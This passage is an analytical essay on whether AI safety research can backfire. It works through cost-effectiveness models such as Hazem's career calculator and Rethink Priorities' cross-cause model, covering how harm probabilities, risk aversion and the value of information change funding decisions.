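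Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who declared a conflict of interest, answered with a dartboard analogy. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want, some other parts of the board are terrible, and missing the board scores zero. If developers were going to miss the board, improving their aim could do harm. Byrnes thinks they will hit it anyway, because every company wants its AI to do roughly what the company intends, so better aim brings them closer to the bullseye. He said this depends on the kind of AI he expects. MichaelStJules wasn't convinced that better aim would reduce suffering even if developers were certain to hit the board.

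This example uses invented numbers to separate the disagreement about facts from the one about values. A complete miss causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss causes 10, and a bullseye causes none. The last column also counts a bullseye as 100 units of good.

| Chances of a miss, near miss and bullseye without safety work | With safety work | Change in expected suffering | Change in value if a good future also counts |
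|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 60%, 20%, 20% | +0.3 | +14.7 |
| 0%, 60%, 40% | 0%, 40%, 60% | −2.0 | +22.0 |

In the first row, two people who accept the same probabilities disagree about whether the work does good, because one cares only about suffering. In the second row, which resembles Byrnes's picture, they agree.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives a more extreme case, in which a sign error makes an AI maximise what it was supposed to minimise. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI with the goal of reducing suffering could at best remove that millionth, while one with the sign reversed would produce the maximum. With *G* at one millionth and *L* at 1, the break-even chance is 99.9999%, so giving an AI this goal would be harmful on average if the chance of the error were even slightly above one in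 a million. Someone who values only happiness would see little danger in the same kind of error if the future would otherwise contain little happiness, since the error could remove only that small amount. The essay calls its calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is harmful.

For people who mainly want to prevent terrible outcomes, *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* rates alignment work as roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. It recommends building systems that people can correct after deployment, and advises against trying to specify human values completely in early designs. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* also favours targeted research, such as work on near misses and AI designs less prone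 to destructive conflict, because broader efforts have many effects and could backfire.

Byrnes thinks most technical safety research is good according to some reasonable values and harmless according to the rest. His example is working out what would happen if a programmer made a sign error. MichaelStJules agrees that the main dispute is how much research is like this, but suspects that far more of it involves trading one terrible risk against another. Where MichaelStJules is right, a funder can't estimate *L* without first deciding how much suffering matters compared with extinction.

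## What cost-effectiveness models show once harm is included

Leaving harm out of a cost-effectiveness model of AI safety work sets the average loss to zero. Hazem (2026) did this without noticing in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* He was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, deciding between safety research and starting a company so that he could give money away. Aiming for a cautious estimate, he calculated that one more early-career researcher does as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which can save a life for about $4,000.

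### A calculator with no harm in it

The calculator starts with the chance of an AI catastrophe, which Hazem set at 0.75%. He assumed that each doubling of the field's total research effort cuts this risk by a relative 5%. A student graduating in 2029 would have about 3.6 working years before artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with the full range of human abilities) either makes the work unnecessary or ends in disaster. New researchers produce less than average, so those years count as 1.7 years of average work, out of roughly 15,000 for the whole field. He guessed that 30% of the contribution would be lost if the student did something else, and estimated that the equivalent of 90 billion present and future people are at stake.

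These inputs make the career worth $13.6 million in ordinary donations. But donations lose value if AGI is near, because AI might soon end poverty anyway or kill the people the charities have saved. Hazem estimated that donations keep 74% of their value. Matching the career would therefore take $18.4 million in donations, or $5.1 million for each of the 3.6 years.

The 0.75% figure was a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but in May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25%. Hazem had used Claude to find sources and couldn't say where the lower figure came from. He added a warning that other numbers might be wrong too, but otherwise left the post unchanged. He now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. If the result rises in proportion to the risk, a 25% risk would raise it from $5.1 million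 to about $170 million a year.

Even a 33-fold correction can't make the result negative, because the calculator, like Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, only multiplies positive numbers. Hazem listed what someone would have to believe to reject a safety career, such as that catastrophe is very unlikely or that researchers are easy to replace. These beliefs make the benefit small but not negative. He was looking for a lower bound on the career's value. If the work can do harm, that bound is below zero, and raising the risk to 25% lowers it further.

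Michael Dickens commented that the possibility of net harm was the biggest thing missing from the model. He believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell. Hazem replied that he hadn't thought of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the effects of working on AI will obviously outweigh everything else a person does, and that "having the sign end up positive" is the hard part. He thinks work is hardly ever neutral, because even nonsense does harm by taking up attention, and researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope. His comment concerns the same omission, but he gave no probabilities that could be put into the calculator.

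To account for harm, Hazem suggested assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of safety staff lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, but asked whether this was too crude. The average effect is then an 8% cut in risk (0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10%). This is more than the original 5% because the change also doubles the assumed benefit, so the headline figure would rise to about $8.2 million a year. With 5% in both directions, it would fall to about $4.1 million.

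In the repaired version, the harm would cancel the benefit only if each doubling raised the risk by 90% in the bad case, nine times the cut in the good case. If the chance of a good effect were 60%, which is Schmied's guess for the field so far, a 15% rise would be enough. So the repaired result depends heavily on the 90% chance of a good effect, for which Hazem gave no evidence.

The repair also applies one direction to the whole field, although a student can choose between kinds of work, some of which may help while others do harm. Dickens said that he probably wouldn't advise anyone to start a safety career without a theory of why past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. He considered such a theory more important than adjusting a model's inputs.

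### A model in which projects can backfire

Dickens had earlier worked as a contractor on a model that allows for harm, the *cross-cause cost-effectiveness model*. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released it in 2023 to compare work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The user enters a range for each uncertain input, and the program draws values from those ranges 150,000 times. For each simulation, it also randomly selects whether the project succeeds, does nothing or backfires. In some simulations the project prevents human extinction, and in others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

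Mo Putera reported the defaults in Rethink Priorities' model for a small project on AI misalignment. The project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and if it does have one, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good. Some accounts instead give a 97.3% chance of no effect, which is the default for a separate megaproject costing billions of dollars. When a user asked why the larger project was more likely to achieve nothing, the Rethink Priorities team agreed with the user's reasoning and said it would probably update the templates.

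Putera described the harm as a 30% rise in the probability of extinction. This rise is 30% of the reduction in risk that the project would have achieved if it had gone well, not 30% of the total risk. A user quoted the small project's default benefit as a cut in risk of at most 55 in a million. If the total risk were 10%, a 30% rise in it would be 30,000 in a million, more than 500 times that maximum.

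On the correct reading, the expected value is 0.036 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 0.022, where 1 is the benefit of a successful project. If the project has an effect, the chance that the effect is good must be above 0.3/1.3, or 23%, for the expected value to be positive, and the default is 70%. The project would do harm on average only if the harm were more than about 2.3 times the benefit, which is nearly eight times the default harm.

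A much smaller harm would reduce the expected value to zero if it occurred in the cases that the model treats as neutral. A member of the Rethink Priorities team explained that "no effect" means that no disaster was averted, and that the model leaves out side effects such as missed opportunities because they would add noise. Yudkowsky's point about distraction concerns these side effects. Since projects have "no effect" 96.4% of the time in the model, harm equal to 2.3% of a successful project's benefit in each of those cases would be enough.

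Rethink Priorities told users to put "very little trust" in these default inputs. It had planned to base them on the best evidence and expert opinion, but couldn't get agreement. One user warned that people would adopt them anyway. More than two years later Putera was still quoting them, though he said the exact figures mattered less than the lesson he drew from them.

Some of the model's limits would remain even with better inputs. Users can't set a separate distribution for harm, so they can't specify that harms have a heavier tail than benefits. The team accepted that separate settings would be more realistic but preferred a simpler model. The program also draws each input independently. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects backfire more often in worlds where humanity would spread quickly through space, the expected value might be "massively negative". With the small project's defaults,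 this would happen if the futures lost were on average about eight times as valuable as the futures saved.

When a user sets the model to include effects far into the future, the average can be positive in one run of 150,000 simulations and negative in the next. One commenter guessed that a project might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. A run would then contain only one or two simulations in which the project mattered, and the one with the largest future at stake would largely determine the average. A team member said that if projects backfire in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of runs might have a negative average. The sign of one run's average is therefore little more informative than a single random draw of whether the project helps or backfires. A stable expected value requires billions of simulations.

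### Results with and without risk aversion

In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy invented twelve scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk, counting benefits only over the next 120 to 180 years. Two of the scenarios differ only in the chance that the project's effect, if it has one, is harmful, which is 45% in one and 10% in the other. The table gives the project's value in each scenario, in healthy years of life per $1,000. Most of the risk-averse figures are approximate because Duffy reported them as rounded logarithms.

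| What the funder evaluates | 45% chance that an effect is harmful | 10% chance that an effect is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 88 | 188 |
| Own effect, slight risk aversion, Buchak's formula | −16 | +2 |
| Own effect, slight risk aversion, a rival formula | −6 | +32 |
| Change in risk, with strong dislike of unclear odds | +25 | +126 |
| State of the world, moderate risk aversion | +13 | +25 |

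For a risk-neutral funder, the higher chance of harm roughly halves the project's value. With either chance of harm, the project still does better than malaria nets, which save about 19 healthy years of life per $1,000 in the same report. But the riskier version is worse than doing nothing for a funder who is even slightly averse to risk in the difference they make. It still has a positive score if the funder is instead averse to risk in how the world turns out overall.

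Duffy found the same reversal in every scenario with a 45% chance of harm. She concludes that projects with a 90% chance of doing good, if they have any effect, can withstand a small to moderate amount of this aversion. Her results support this less clearly than she suggests, because one of those projects has a negative value under Buchak's formula and another has a value of about zero.

The labels "slight" and "moderate" are also matters of judgement. Duffy told users of the Rethink Priorities model that she had set the levels partly by intuition and partly from a Twitter poll. About a third of the risk-averse respondents would give up saving 10 lives for certain only for a more than 5% chance of saving 1,000, although any chance above 1% has the higher expected value. She took the 5% threshold as a reasonable cut-off for moderate risk aversion.

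The inputs to Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities guarantee that all twelve projects have a positive expected value, because the harm (*L*) is at most about as large as the benefit (*G*) and an effect is always more likely to be good than bad. Duffy lists both the positive expected values and the limit on harm among the assumptions that favour existential risk work. A reader who thinks *L* may be several times *G* therefore can't use her results to decide whether such a project does good on average.

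Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on this research, explains that a project expected to cut risk by a very large amount can lose half its value to possible harm and still beat malaria nets. With more realistic reductions, the same loss can change which option is better. In a ranking she called speculative, Clatterbuck also ordered some AI work by how well it would suit risk-averse people, with governance and evaluations first, then a pause in AI development, and designing new agent abilities last. Someone who shares Richard Ngo's doubts about evaluations and governance work would have to enter a much lower chance of benefit, and that estimate can't come from a formula for risk aversion.

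In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a charitable fund based on a successor to the 2023 model (Rethink Priorities 2026). The new model covers an AI safety fund, allows for projects that have no effect or backfire, and scores each option under eight attitudes to risk, from plain expected value to giving significant extra weight to avoiding harm. Rethink Priorities acknowledges in its *Frequently asked questions* that most inputs are still single estimates instead of distributions. Extra money may also do less good because the extra projects succeed less often or because they backfire more often, and the model doesn't separate these two reasons.

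A risk-neutral donor is indifferent between a project that could do harm and one that couldn't if their expected values are equal. Suppose one project has a 50% chance of doing 1 unit of good and otherwise does nothing, while another has a 70% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 20% chance of doing 1 unit of harm. Both have an expected value of 0.50, but a donor who gives harm double weight would score the first at 0.50 and the second at 0.30.

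### What it is worth to find out first

Putera concluded that AI safety work needs to be robustly positive, and that anyone with some aversion to risk should make it a priority to resolve uncertainty about the sign. How much this is worth can be calculated. The *value of information* is the improvement in the expected result from learning something before choosing. If a funder could learn *V* exactly, it would fund the project when *V* is positive and otherwise get zero by doing nothing. Without this knowledge, the best it can do is the larger of the project's expected value and zero. The difference is the *value of perfect information*:

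Value of perfect information = *E*[max(*V*, 0)] − max(*E*[*V*], 0)

The first term equals *pG* because the funder avoids all the harm. If the project's expected value is positive, the formula reduces to *qL*, the expected harm the funder would otherwise have caused. If it is negative, the formula reduces to *pG*, the expected good the funder would otherwise have missed.

Real studies can be wrong, so the last column of the table shows the value of a study that is right 80% of the time about whether the project helps or harms. In every row, the average gain is 1 and the project is certain to have some effect.

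| Chance of net benefit | Average loss | Expected value of acting now | Value of perfect information | Value of the 80% study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | +0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 1 | +0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.3 | +0.61 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 70% | 3 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

For the 55% project, knowing in advance whether it will help or harm is worth more than four times as much as the project itself. The third row uses the 2023 defaults for a small alignment project that has an effect. Perfect information adds only 0.09 to that project's expected value of 0.61. The fallible study adds nothing, because the project would still do good on average after a discouraging result, so a risk-neutral funder would go ahead anyway. The study would have to be right about 89% of the time before it could change the decision.

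So if the funder is risk-neutral, the defaults Putera quoted only weakly support his advice. The advice is much stronger for the people he had in mind, since someone who counts harm five times as heavily would score the same project at 0.25, and knowing the sign would add 0.45. It is also strong for anyone who doubts that the harm is only 30% of the benefit, as the last row shows. A funder needs some view of *L* to tell whether the sign is worth investigating, so it may be better to start with a rough estimate of how bad the worst outcomes could be.

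Large funders can spread the cost of an investigation over many grants. On the $200 million budget that Rethink Priorities assumed for its recommended allocation, a million-dollar model would pay for itself if it improved the results by 0.5%. That is easy to achieve if some grants do harm and the model helps the fund avoid them. Rethink Priorities argues that even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending a million dollars on modelling when hundreds of millions are at stake, but this is an arithmetic error, because 0.001% of $200 million is only $2,000.

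Delaying a project to gather information also reduces its value. With the 2023 defaults, a funder should wait to learn whether the project does net good or harm only if the delay would reduce its value by less than 13%. For the 55% project, that threshold is 82%. By Hazem's own productivity figures, starting a year late would cut a new researcher's output before AGI by about 41%, which would be too much with the 2023 defaults but acceptable for the 55% project. However, Hazem doesn't graduate until 2029, so he can investigate while he studies without starting any later.

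If harm builds up slowly, it may be better to start at once and stop if things go badly. Suppose the 55% project would run for ten years and its first year would reveal whether it was beneficial or harmful. Stopping a harmful project then would limit the harm to a tenth of the ten-year total, so the expected value would be 0.55 − 0.045, or about 0.51. That is almost as good as knowing in advance whether the project is harmful. If all the harm comes from one irreversible step, such as publishing a method that every developer can copy, finding out afterwards can't improve the decision to take it.

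Investigating a risk can itself be dangerous. Clatterbuck gives the example of searching for viruses that could cause the next pandemic. The search might give vaccine makers a head start, but it could be disastrous if the results reached the wrong people. Training a more powerful AI model to test whether a safety method still works on it carries a similar risk.

The net effect of safety work can remain unclear even in hindsight. Years after ChatGPT's release, Ngo and Sam Marks agreed on much of the history of RLHF but did not settle whether its net effect was good. Dickens's test requires less knowledge. A researcher who thinks earlier work did harm by making AI easier to sell can ask, before publishing, whether companies would pay for the new result.
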